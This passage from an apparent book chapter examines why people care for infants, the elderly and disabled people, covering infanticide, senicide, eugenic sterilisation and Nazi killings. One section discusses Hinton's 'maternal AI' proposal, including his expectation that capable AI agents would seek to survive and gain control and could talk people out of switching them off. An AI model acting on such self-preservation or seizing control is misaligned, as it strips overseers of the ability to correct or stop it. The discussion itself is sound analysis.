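Parents have an evolutionary reason to care for their infants, as Hamilton's rule shows, so their love is weak evidence about how people treat strangers. A woman who would run into a burning house for her son may never give anything to an orphanage. Parental love can still be unselfish, since a father who sits up with a sick baby is thinking about the baby and not about his genes.

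A baby cannot agree to a social contract or keep one. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, points out that care typically arises in close personal relationships and does not fit accounts of cooperation as a social contract.

### Raising children together

Human mothers rarely raise children alone. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, in *Are we still human if robots help raise our babies?*, explores how millions of years of shared childcare shaped the human brain. Biologists call shared childcare cooperative breeding and the helpers alloparents. Chimpanzee mothers seldom let anyone else hold a new baby, and usually wait five or six years before having another. Mothers in foraging societies have babies three or four years apart, while the older child still depends on adults for food. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), Hrdy argues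 that they could raise children born this close together only with help from grandmothers, fathers, older children and others.

*Who keeps children alive?* (Sear and Mace, 2008) reviewed studies of 45 populations, mostly without modern contraception. In almost all of them, at least one relative besides the mother improved a child's chances of survival. Maternal grandmothers often did, while fathers made a less consistent difference.

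An infant who relied on several people had to attract their attention and judge who was likely to help. Hrdy thinks that infants who did this well survived more often, and that humans therefore became unusually interested in what others think and feel. If she is right, sympathy developed partly between adults and helpless babies, not only among the armed equals in Boehm's account. The equal-power hypothesis would then leave out an important source of human cooperation.

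Nobody can observe how people raised children a million years ago. Sharing childcare also doesn't always make animals gentle. Meerkats feed one another's pups, but dominant females often kill the pups of their subordinates. Mothers that rely on helpers can also be more likely to abandon their young when they lack help. In a captive population of cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys that breed cooperatively, mothers without helpers abandoned 57% of their young, compared with about 12% for mothers with helpers.

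### How infants attract care

In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks make adults feel protective. Glocker and colleagues (2009) tested this by altering photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these proportions. The 122 students in the study rated the babies with exaggerated features as cuter and said they felt more motivated to look after them, although they didn't have to act on it.

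Crying calls for a more immediate response. Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 new mothers in 11 countries, who tended to respond to crying by picking up their babies and talking to them. Cats seem to exploit the same sensitivity. McComb and colleagues (2009) found that some cats add a cry-like sound to their purr when they want food, and that people judge this purr more urgent and less pleasant than an ordinary one.

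Babies cannot punish parents who respond badly to them, but they can put pressure on them by crying. Babies who cry more may get more food when it is scarce. The psychiatrist Marten deVries had classified some Maasai babies in East Africa as easy or difficult before a severe drought. When he looked for them afterwards, five of seven easy babies had died but only one of six difficult ones. Thirteen babies are too few to establish the effect. Crying can also provoke violence. Reijneveld and colleagues (2004) surveyed the parents of 3,259 Dutch infants, and 5.6% of those with six-month-olds admitted that they had smothered, slapped or shaken the baby at least once because of its crying.

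### Parents who kill or abandon newborns

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for reasons people killed newborns, and found 112 reasons across 35 of the societies. Most concerned a baby whom the husband had not fathered, a baby who was deformed or very ill, or a mother who could not cope because she had twins, had no man to support her or was still nursing an older child. The records show which reasons people recognised, but not how often they acted on them.

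Bugos and McCarthy (1984) tried to count infanticides among the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay. In their sample, mothers had killed nearly four in ten newborns, often when they were young and their marriages were unstable. Some of these women later raised other children devotedly, so they didn't simply lack maternal feelings. They made the decision at birth, before they became attached to the baby.

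Other parents left their babies for strangers to raise. From 1756 to 1760, Parliament paid London's Foundling Hospital to accept every baby people brought. The hospital took in 14,934 children, of whom only about 4,400 lived long enough to start an apprenticeship. Taxpayers had been willing to help other people's babies, but Parliament ended open admission when the cost rose.

A child's expected usefulness also affects how parents treat it. Where sons support their elderly parents and daughters join their husbands' families, some parents have killed or neglected girls, and since ultrasound became available, some have aborted female foetuses. The UN Population Fund estimated in 2020 that the world had about 140 million fewer women and girls than it would have had without these practices.

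### Step-parents and adopters

If shared genes explain parental care, step-parents should provide less of it on average. In Canadian records from 1974 to 1990, Daly and Wilson found that each year stepfathers beat to death about 322 of every million children under five who lived with them, compared with 2.6 per million for genetic fathers. The stepfathers' rate was more than 120 times as high, but over 99.9% of these stepchildren were not killed in this way in a given year.

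The ratio depends on how many small children live with stepfathers, which official statistics often record badly. If researchers undercount these children, stepfathers look more dangerous than they are. Using newer British data, Nobes and colleagues (2019) put the ratio at about 16. Stepfathers of small children also tend to be young, and young men are more violent. When Nobes and colleagues adjusted for the men's age, the ratio fell to about 6.

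In Sweden, Temrin and colleagues (2000) found no extra risk to stepchildren. Daly and Wilson replied that the study had combined toddlers, who face the most danger and seldom have step-parents, with older children. The youngest stepchildren probably do face some extra risk, but much less than Daly and Wilson first thought. Lack of shared genes may not explain all of that risk, since violent men may be more likely to move in with a woman who already has children.

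Adoptive parents are a useful comparison with stepparents because they too usually have no genetic tie to the child. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found more maltreatment than usual in Dutch stepfamilies but not in adoptive families. Using a survey of about 13,000 American families, Laura Hamilton and colleagues (2007) found that adoptive couples gave their children at least as much time and money as genetic parents did. Agencies screen adopters, who also tend to be richer, but the largest difference may be that adopters set out to have a child, while a stepfather often takes on a child because he wants to be with its parent.

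Evolution can explain adoption without predicting that adopters will benefit from it. Parental feelings respond to a baby's face, cries and presence, and a baby in a forager's camp was often a relative. The anthropologist Joan Silk found in 1980 that people on Pacific islands, where adoption was common, mostly adopted the children of relatives. Today the same feelings can attach a couple to an unrelated baby from another continent.

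Adopters nearly meet the test for care, because they give up money and sleep for someone else's child, though they also get a child to love. Not everyone who took in children did so out of care. In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes American families in the 1870s who wanted orphans old enough to work, while mothers had to pay "baby farmers" to take unwanted infants. By the 1930s, some couples were paying $1,000 or more for a baby on the black market. People had begun to want babies for company and affection, though babies were no more useful than before.

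### Protection from relatives, the law and growing up

Relatives protect infants from strangers, but when a baby is killed, the killer is usually a parent. Only other relatives, neighbours or the state can protect a baby from her own parent. English law had long treated killing a baby as a crime, but Parliament did not pass a general law against parental cruelty until 1889, 67 years after it protected cattle from cruelty. Most countries still let parents hit their children, although hitting another adult in the same way would be assault.

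Threats of punishment do little to protect a baby when nobody else knows it exists. In 1999 Texas began letting parents leave a newborn with hospital or emergency staff without fear of prosecution, and every other American state later passed a similar law. Wilson and colleagues (2020) found that the rate of homicide on the day of birth fell by two thirds between 1989–1998 and 2008–2017. Other changes may have contributed, but the laws at least gave desperate parents an alternative.

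Most infants also grow up to have some power over their parents, who may want help from an adult daughter or fear her resentment. This gives parents a reason to treat an older child well, but the reason is weaker in infancy because nobody remembers it. It also cannot explain why parents and nurses look after a baby who will die within months.

### Hinton's proposal for maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, thinks humans could survive superintelligence the way babies survive in their parents' care. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that a baby and her mother are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, as Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026 and in Tenerife that October.

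Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay in existence and gain control, because both would help it achieve almost any other goal. He doesn't think people could keep such a system submissive. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he argued that it could persuade whoever controlled the off switch not to use it, so people would have to make sure it did not want to take over. His example is a mother, who cannot bear to hear her baby cry, gets a hormonal reward for looking after it, and genuinely cares about it. Hinton wants to build AI systems that similarly care more about people than about themselves.

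Hinton argues that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code wouldn't want to delete its concern for people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) gives his example of a mother who would like to sleep when her baby cries but would not give up her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good answer, since an agent that cares about people has a reason to go on caring, but it assumes that the developers got the care right, and it doesn't rule out accidental changes during further training. Hinton expects that if one AI mother did turn against humans, the others would restrain her. People would then depend on third-party protection provided by AI systems they could not restrain themselves.

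Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build such a system. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligence consistently put human safety first.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested a small version of the idea in which the AI starts as the child. In a simulated world, people get thirsty, and the child, a neural network, can bring them water or earn a reward from its own task. A "mother" network blocks harmful actions and trains the child to score each action by what it would do to the person affected. After the mother network is removed, a veto rules out any action that scores below a threshold if a better one is available. The child then chooses among the remaining actions based on its own reward.

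The veto matters because a large enough reward can outweigh care when care is only one factor in a decision. Suppose the network multiplies each reward by a care score. A harmful action with a reward of 100 and a score of 0.2 comes to 20, which beats the 10 from a harmless action with a reward of 10 and a score of 1. Mohseni's model has a similar problem, since a party with insatiable goals must put ever more weight on the weak as it becomes more capable. With the veto, Balogh's networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But Balogh defined harm in advance, in a world with only 27 kinds of situation and action, and protected the veto from change. The experiment doesn't show whether a network would choose to keep its veto, as Hinton's answer about rewriting code requires.

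### Objections to the proposal

Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and friend of Hinton's, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her objection resembles Ridge's argument that Hume's gentle treatment would let the strong overrule the weak for their own good. Hinton accepts that people would no longer be in charge. He thinks technology executives who picture a brilliant assistant taking their orders are hoping for the impossible. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes his remark that an assistant can be fired but "you can’t fire your mother", which is reassuring only if the AI treats people well.

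Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AI than instil human values. This approach leaves open what people could offer a superintelligence that no longer needed them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun would hardwire AI systems to pursue set goals within limits that include empathy and subservience to humans. Hinton thinks a superintelligence would find ways around subservience.

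Boran objects that the metaphor treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hrdy's work partly supports this criticism, because fathers, grandmothers and siblings also raise children. But Hinton could speak of parents instead of mothers without changing his argument. Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal feelings depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine might therefore only simulate care, and stop when its incentives changed. This is a reason to doubt that human evidence applies to machines, though human parents, who have this chemistry and physiology, have also abandoned children when circumstances changed.

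Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether a maternal instinct exists. It cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that attachment often develops through time spent with a baby. If she is right, developers could not simply copy an instinct, but a machine might still learn to care, as adoptive parents do.

### What a baby controls

A baby's cry can get her mother out of bed, but the baby cannot make her mother do much else. A mother takes a knife away from a screaming toddler, has him vaccinated while he struggles, and chooses his food, language and home. Controlling someone normally means getting your way when they disagree, and parents usually win their disagreements with infants. A cry works because the mother already wants to help, so Hinton's example of a baby controlling its mother is better evidence that care can protect the powerless than that the powerless can control anyone.

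It also isn't quite the only example of its kind. *Ophiocordyceps* fungi, which have no brain, make infected ants climb a plant and bite into it before they die. The fungi interfere with the ant's body and don't need the ant to care about them.

Hinton also describes a mother's love as unconditional, which the history of infanticide contradicts. Human parents have often withheld care when a child came at a bad time, had the wrong father or was the wrong sex. A faithful copy of human parental instincts might include these conditions, so developers would have to build something more dependable.

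Good parents also prepare a child to manage without them. On a slide he showed in Toronto, Hinton hoped that AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential" (quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). Unlike children, who catch up with their parents, people would never catch up with a superintelligence. It might still respect their choices, as a good mother respects her grown son's, but they could not make it do so.

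*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares humans to parents who would teach a young AI and gradually loosen their control as it matured. In human families, parents may eventually grow frail and depend on the children they raised.

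## The elderly and disabled people

A frail old man can be as helpless as an infant, but he will not grow up to repay anyone, and under Hamilton's rule his relatives have little reason to keep him alive. Someone with a severe disability from birth may never have been able to repay help or punish neglect. Many old and disabled people fared badly, but others received years of laborious care, which is hard to explain if people treated well only those who were strong, useful or likely to pass on shared genes. Some of the earliest evidence of such care comes from Neanderthals.

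### Neanderthals who needed help

Shanidar 1 is the skeleton of a Neanderthal man who died in what is now northern Iraq about 50,000 years ago, aged between 40 and 50. Long before his death, a blow had crushed the bone around his left eye. He had also lost his right forearm and hand, and he walked with a limp. In *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*, Trinkaus and Villotte (2017) report that bony growths had made him deaf in the right ear and probably hard of hearing in the left. They argue that a man with all these impairments, who could not hear a predator coming, would have needed other people's help. They accept that some of the injuries would be weak evidence of this on their own, since wild apes can survive the loss of an eye or a hand.

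He may still have been useful to those people, since a man with one good hand can mind children or prepare food. A disabled child had less to offer. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a fragment of ear bone from Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. It came from a child who lived to at least six with severe hearing loss and attacks of vertigo. Of the syndromes the researchers considered, only Down syndrome fitted all the malformations. Such a child would probably have sucked weakly as a baby and walked late. The researchers doubt that a mother in a mobile group could have managed this alone for six years, so they infer that others helped her. A wild chimpanzee with Down syndrome lived for 23 months while her older sister helped their mother care for her. The infant died after her sister had her own baby to care for and stopped helping.

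The case rests on one small bone from a disturbed layer that nobody has dated, although its shape gives a 94% probability that the child was a Neanderthal. The helpers were probably relatives too. Survival to that age also seems to have been rare. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* reports six new cases of Down syndrome and confirms one known case in DNA from 9,855 people. None of the seven lived past 16 months. Many babies with Down syndrome have heart defects that no one could repair until the twentieth century, so these deaths are not evidence of neglect.

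### What bones can show about care

Lorna Tilley, an archaeologist and former nurse, developed a method for inferring care from skeletons. The researcher diagnoses the person's condition, then works out what they could not have done in their way of life and whether they needed help. If they did, the researcher reconstructs that help, such as feeding, washing or carrying, and only then draws conclusions about the community. Tilley and Cameron turned these steps into a web application that prompts researchers to set out their reasoning so that others can check it.

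Tilley's best-known case is a man from Man Bac in Vietnam, who died about 4,000 years ago in his mid-twenties. According to KPBS (2020), he had a genetic disease that fused bones in his spine, and Tilley estimates that he was at least partly paralysed in all four limbs for his last ten years. Tilley and Oxenham conclude in *Survival against the odds* that his community looked after him continuously. Someone must have fed and cleaned him, and turned him regularly to prevent pressure sores, which can be fatal if they become infected.

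Dettwyler (1991), in *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?*, had objected to this kind of inference. A skeleton can show that someone was impaired, but not how well they lived or what their companions felt about them. People who see compassion in such bones often assume that a disabled person contributed nothing, that everyone else in the group was productive, and that keeping a disabled person alive is always right. The anthropologist David DeGusta later questioned whether there had been any help at all. According to Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils*, he found that wild monkeys and apes survive tooth loss and bone disease as bad as those of a French Neanderthal whose discoverers thought she needed help with her food.

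Spikins, Needham and colleagues (2018), in *Calculated or caring?*, reply with cases in which the patient was dying. A Neanderthal man from La Ferrassie in France had a bone disease that usually accompanies serious lung or heart disease. He lived with it for two to 14 months, and by the end he would have been unable to hunt or walk far. His companions had seen enough illness to know that he would not recover and so could not repay them, yet they apparently kept him fed and then buried him.

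The carers at La Ferrassie could have expected help in return from other people, if not from the dying man. Spikins and colleagues point out that people who show they will make sacrifices for others are more likely to get help when they need it. Nearly everyone did need it. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, even young men were too ill or injured to hunt on about one day in three. Spikins and colleagues think that sincere concern for others evolved because, over many generations, it benefited those who felt it. If so, the carers may have been thinking only of the sick man. Dettwyler is right that no bone can confirm this, but his care is hard to explain if Neanderthals fed only those who would work again.

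The skeletons are also a biased sample. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* notes that Tilley lists 38 cases of probable care, from 1.77 million years ago to the seventeenth century, out of thousands of reports of people who survived with a serious condition. People abandoned beside a trail are much less likely to be excavated. No known Neanderthal skeleton has a leg injury that would have prevented walking at the time of death, and Trinkaus once suggested on this basis that Neanderthals commonly abandoned old people who could not keep up. Spikins and colleagues answer that there are few skeletons and that most come from caves a person with such an injury could not have reached.

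### Killing and abandoning the old

Anthropologists have found that some small societies neglected, abandoned or killed old people who became infirm. Leo Simmons compared 71 societies in *The Role of the Aged in Primitive Society* (1945). Of the 39 whose treatment of old people was clearly documented, 18 customarily neglected or abandoned them. The UIA's encyclopedia of world problems cites a comparison of about 95 societies, of which 13 killed infirm old people and nine abandoned or exposed them. The anthropologist Anthony Glascock used a broader category that included withholding food or care, and found such treatment in about half of roughly forty societies.

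Much of the difference between these counts comes from their definitions. None of the counts gives the number of victims, because a society that killed one old woman in living memory counts the same as one that did so every winter.

Glascock found that many of these societies also honoured old people, treating them well while they were active and much worse once they became decrepit. In *Killing infants and the aged in nonindustrial societies*, Shalinsky and Glascock argue that people killed infants and the old occasionally, in response to short-term changes in conditions. They argue that communities did not regard these killings as murder because they had come to see the victims as outsiders who were not fully human. Old people could therefore lose the moral standing they had held for most of their lives in their last months.

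Scarcity and mobility seem to have made killing or abandoning the old more likely. TED's *What its like to grow old in different parts of the world* cites the geographer Jared Diamond, who observes that people typically kill the old in nomadic communities or in harsh places with few resources. iiab.live's *Senicide* reports that Inuit rarely left the old to die except during famines, and that the last known case was in 1939.

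The anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado describe the effect of mobility in *Ache Life History* (1996). They used interviews to reconstruct births and deaths among the Ache before the 1970s, when they still lived in the forest and moved camp almost every day. One man said that he used to kill old women, including his own aunts. Another man fell ill and was left behind by his band, and vultures gathered in the tree above him. He recovered and caught up with the others, who took him back. The Ache also fed injured hunters on one day in three. According to Spikins and colleagues, they were most willing to look after an old man if he had been a generous hunter.

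People who left the old behind could still care about them. A family that has to walk all day may be unable to carry both a grandmother and a toddler, and may grieve at leaving her. The Chukchi of Siberia had a custom in which an old person asked to die, but someone who knows she has become a burden is not choosing freely.

### What the old can offer or threaten

Many old people had something to bargain with. Baker and Jacobsen (2024), in *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, turned Simmons's data into numerical scales. Good treatment of the old correlated with their share of practical work (0.38) and with how much advice and knowledge they supplied (0.43), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation between societies, so usefulness leaves most of it unexplained. Good treatment could also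 lead the old to give more advice, since people who respect them may ask for it more often.

Property helped too, and Simmons called property rights "lifesavers for the aged". An old man who owned the herd could decide who got it. Other old people benefited from beliefs about age. The Chukchi held that reindeer milk harmed the young, which left more of it for their elders. In several societies people thought that the old could cause disease by magic, so an old woman with this reputation had a means of retaliation against neighbours who believed in it.

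Younger adults also have a selfish reason to support old people who cannot repay them. Their own children may later treat them the same way. In a story by the Brothers Grimm, a couple make their trembling old father eat from a wooden bowl in the corner. They bring him back to the table after they find their small son making a trough for them to eat from when he is grown up. In Baker and Jacobsen's model, parents similarly put effort into teaching their children to value the old, and the children later support their parents in proportion to that effort.

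This insurance works only if the next generation is willing to support the old. *Can China afford rapid aging?* describes rural families in which old people have lost their authority and children respect their parents less than they once did. Some old people kill themselves when they can no longer look after themselves and have no children to help them or nursing home to go to.

### Sterilisation and the Nazi killings

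Industrial states had far more food than forager bands and did not have to carry anyone from camp to camp, but several of them harmed disabled people in the twentieth century. Supporters of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, persuaded governments to sterilise people whom doctors called feeble-minded or insane. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one.

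| Country | Period | People sterilised under eugenic laws |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907–1970s | more than 60,000 |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | about 400,000 |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | about 63,000, some of them willingly |
| Japan | 1948–1996 | about 25,000, at least 16,500 without consent |

Three of these countries were democracies for most or all of the period, and their courts and voters did little to stop it. Most of the victims were poor, and many lived in institutions where few outsiders saw them.

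Germany went on to kill disabled people. In 1939 doctors and nurses began to murder disabled children with drugs and starvation. For adults, the government sent institutions a form for each patient that asked about diagnosis, ability to work and visitors. Medical assessors in Berlin used the forms to decide who would be killed, usually without meeting the patients. Buses took the chosen patients to one of six killing centres, where staff gassed them. By the programme's own count, it killed 70,273 people this way between January 1940 and August 1941. Historians who have studied the patients' files found that being able to work was the best protection, so patients whose labour was not needed were more likely to be killed.

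Officials also calculated that the killings would save about 885 million marks over ten years, or roughly one mark per year for each of Germany's 80 million or so inhabitants. An Ache band might have had to choose between an old woman and a child, but Germany could easily have afforded to let these people live.

Relatives did not always protect the patients either. In 1920 Ewald Meltzer, the director of a home for disabled children in Saxony, asked parents whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life. He opposed such killing and expected them to refuse, but 119 of the 162 who replied said yes. Twenty years later some families protested or brought a patient home, while others accepted a letter that falsely gave pneumonia or appendicitis as the cause of death.

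Church leaders mostly complained in private until 3 August 1941, when Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit. He appealed partly to his listeners' self-interest, warning that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could kill anyone who grew old and soldiers who came home disabled. People copied the sermon and passed it around the country. Nazi leaders discussed hanging Galen but feared losing Catholic support during the war. On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients.

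The order ended the transports to the gas chambers, but not the murder of disabled people. The killing of children continued. From 1942 doctors and nurses in ordinary hospitals killed adults with overdoses and starvation diets, which attracted less attention than buses and smoking chimneys. The programme's staff also gassed sick concentration camp prisoners, and many staff members went on to run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. More disabled people died after the order than before it, and most estimates of the total in Germany and occupied Europe are between 250,000 and 300,000. Some historians think Hitler stopped the gassing partly because it had already reached its original target of about 70,000 deaths. The protests probably made a difference too, but only to killing that the public could see.

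### Abuse at home and in institutions

Mistreatment of old people is still common, though few people today would defend it. Yon and colleagues (2017) pooled 52 studies from 28 countries and estimated that 15.7% of people aged 60 and over living in the community had experienced abuse in the past year. Psychological abuse was most common, at 11.6%, followed by financial abuse at 6.8%, neglect at 4.2% and physical abuse at 2.6%. The World Health Organization still uses their estimate of about one in six.

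Abuse rates are higher in institutions. In a second review in 2019, Yon and colleagues found that about a third of residents reported psychological abuse and 14% reported physical abuse. About 64% of staff admitted to abusing a resident in some way within a year, though that figure comes from only a few studies and includes shouting and insults as well as violence. Surveys also tend to leave out people with advanced dementia, who are probably among the most at risk because they cannot report what happened or be sure anyone would believe them.

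When elderly or disabled people are abused at home, the abuser is often a son, daughter or spouse. But relatives also provide most of the help. AARP, an American organisation for older people, estimated that in 2021 family and friends provided about 36 billion hours of unpaid care to adults who needed it. The same dependence makes both the abuse and the care possible, since an old man who relies on his daughter for every meal is in her power whether she treats him well or badly.

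### Public money and legal rights

Rich countries now spend large sums on people who cannot support themselves. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend about 8% of national income on public pensions and 1.5% to 2% on long-term care, while the Netherlands spends more than 4% on long-term care. Spending on animal protection is tiny by comparison.

Pensions are weak evidence of care for the elderly. Nearly every taxpayer expects to grow old, and politicians who cut pensions can expect old people to retaliate at the polls. In the 2024 American election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24.

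Disabled people have also won many of their rights by using power. In 1977 more than a hundred of them occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the government signed anti-discrimination rules it had delayed for years. Organisations of disabled people also helped write the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. It gives disabled people equal recognition before the law, the right to live in the community and the right to keep their fertility. More than 190 parties have ratified it, though the United States has not.

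The committee that monitors the convention can criticise governments but cannot compel them to act. In 2022 the European Disability Forum reported that about a dozen EU countries still allowed doctors to sterilise some disabled people without their consent.

People with profound intellectual disabilities cannot protest or negotiate for their rights, so they depend on others to secure them. Nicholas Romeo, who could not speak, suffered at least 63 injuries in about two years at a Pennsylvania state institution. His mother sued, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had a constitutional right to reasonable safety and to freedom from unreasonable restraint. The ruling counts against Hume's prediction that the powerless can rely only on kindness, because staff had to respect these rights whether they were kind or not. However, Romeo still depended on his mother to bring the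 case.

### Care without repayment or relatives

Insurance explains support for people whose condition the taxpayer might one day share. A healthy woman of forty may lose her sight or develop dementia, but she already knows she was not born with a severe disability. She might still want cover for a future child or grandchild, which gives her some selfish reason to pay for people who were, but that reason is weaker for taxpayers who expect neither. As in Sugden's sickness fund, those who pay would gain slightly by excluding people who can never contribute. Modern states nonetheless support people they know will never pay taxes.

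Pressure from relatives and campaigners explains some of this support, since parents of disabled children vote and sue. But they are a small minority and need the agreement of people who have no disabled child. Some disabled adults outlive their parents and have no other family. Nobody needs their work, they cannot punish anyone for neglecting them, and few voters would notice if their care got worse. Governments still pay for their food, housing and nursing, often for decades. This public support is better evidence of care than anything in the Neanderthal record, where the helpers were probably relatives and expected help in return.

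Public support for disabled people does not require each taxpayer to care much about them, because the cost is shared. If one person in a thousand needs lifelong support that costs $100,000 a year, everyone else pays about $100 a year. Many people who accept that bill would not look after a disabled stranger themselves, and the abuse figures show how badly some paid carers treat the people they look after.

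The improvement in the lives of people with Down syndrome is harder to explain by self-interest. According to Conde-Valverde and colleagues, their life expectancy rose from nine years in 1929 to twelve in the 1940s, and is now more than 60 in developed countries. Antibiotics and heart surgery account for much of the increase. But surgeons could repair many heart defects long before they routinely did so for children with Down syndrome, and as late as 1982 an American court let the parents of a newborn boy with the condition refuse a simple operation that would have allowed him to eat. He died after six days. Hospitals now routinely operate on such children, although the children are no more able to retaliate than they were then.

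## Explanations of when concern reaches the powerless

The better treatment of babies with Down syndrome has several possible explanations. Parents and campaigners had become better at taking hospitals to court, which fits the idea that only punishment restrains the strong. But doctors may also have come to care more about these babies, and heart operations had become safer. Telling these explanations apart requires cases where they predict different outcomes.

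### What punishment leaves unexplained

If punishment alone restrains people, how they treat a group should depend on what its members or their protectors can do in return. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), describe a standard evolutionary account of morality with a similar implication. In this account, early humans hunted large, dangerous animals together, and a hunter who got no meat would refuse to join the next hunt. Groups that punished greedy members therefore ate better and won more wars. A morality with this origin would cover useful members of the group and give people little reason to spare anyone else.

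Some conservative thinkers argue that evolution sets narrow limits on human concern, because evolved human nature strongly favours a person's own group and culture can do little to change it. Buchanan and Powell reply that many people already go well beyond those limits. These people believe that animals, foreigners and severely disabled people have moral claims regardless of what they can contribute or threaten, and governments spend money enforcing such claims. Buchanan and Powell call this the "inclusivist anomaly". Natural selection can hardly have directly favoured giving moral standing to prey, because a prehistoric band that did so would have gone hungry.

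Buchanan and Powell read the philosopher Philip Kitcher as arguing that moral concern spreads because it benefits both sides, and that gross inequality cannot last now that the poor have access to more destructive weapons. They object that the costs of global poverty fall mainly on the poor, who can seldom hurt rich countries enough to change anything. Concern for animals is even harder for Kitcher to explain. He suggests that domestication made them members of a larger cooperative society, but broiler chickens gain little from this cooperation.

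The anomaly shows that something besides fear restrains people, but not how strongly. Buchanan and Powell cite humane slaughter laws as evidence of this restraint, but the American law does not protect poultry.

### Reasoning and contact

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer attributes the spread of concern to reasoning. He accepts that kin selection and reciprocity produced the first human altruism. But someone who has to defend his conduct to his group needs a reason that the others could accept too, and this leads him to treat his own interests as no more important than theirs. He then has trouble explaining why he should ignore the interests of people outside the group, or of animals that can suffer. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it may go further than they intended.

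If Singer is right, concern should sometimes reach creatures that are neither useful allies nor appealing. Lobsters are a good test. In 2021 a review of more than 300 scientific studies for the British government found strong evidence that lobsters, crabs and octopuses have feelings. Parliament included them in an animal welfare law the next year, and in December 2025 the government said that boiling them alive was not an acceptable way to kill them. The law does not stop anyone from catching or eating them, so the argument succeeded where people had to give up little.

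People can also reason their way to exclusion, as Sepúlveda did at Valladolid. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that if reasoning drives moral progress, it is hard to explain why the clearest gains came only in the last few centuries, long after philosophers as able as Plato and Aristotle had worked on ethics. Aristotle even defended slavery. Arguments probably matter most once people have other reasons to listen to them.

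Contact with outsiders might give people a reason to care about them. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about 0.21, so contact accounted for about 4% of the variation in prejudice. Gordon Allport, who made the idea famous in 1954, thought that contact worked best between people of equal status. Overseers met enslaved people every day without becoming abolitionists. Most of the British families who gave up sugar to protest slavery had probably never met an enslaved person.

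### Safety and prosperity

Buchanan and Powell think that people become more hostile to outsiders if they grow up with signs of danger from other groups, such as raids, disease or competition for food, and can become more open if they grow up without them. They think this works like the armour of some water fleas, which grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. The armour slows the fleas down and uses energy, so they do better without it in safe water. Being able to develop either way would have been useful to people in prehistory, because strangers could be trading partners, allies or spouses as well as enemies.

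Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that spreads and lasts only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of prehistory. It can erode if those conditions return, or if enough people wrongly believe they have. Some leaders benefit from encouraging that belief. Safety makes wider concern possible but does not ensure it, and Buchanan and Powell consider the recent trend toward it not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

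Buchanan and Powell draw part of their evidence from Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found more xenophobia and stronger loyalty to the in-group in places with more infectious disease. But neighbouring countries share customs as well as diseases, so they are not independent cases. Buchanan and Powell also cite a 2010 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which people from societies with developed markets made fairer offers to strangers in ultimatum games. Fear of refusal cannot be the whole reason, because Henrich's team found a similar pattern in dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse. But in markets people learn to deal fairly with strangers who have something to sell, and many powerless groups have nothing to sell.

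Recent cuts in foreign aid fit the part of the theory about threats better than the part about wealth. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Britain was still rich, but its government thought that Russia had become more dangerous. The theory does not explain as easily why the United States closed its main aid agency the same year without a comparable new threat, or why Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, in the middle of a long war with Napoleon.

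Buchanan and Powell's theory is hard to refute because it allows for false beliefs about threats. Germany was rich and well educated when it began killing disabled people in 1939, but they could answer that Nazi propaganda had persuaded Germans that disabled people threatened the nation's health and wealth. That may be true, but a defender could say something similar about any rich society that turned cruel. A fair test would have to measure how threatened people felt before seeing how they behaved.

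### Measuring the moral circle

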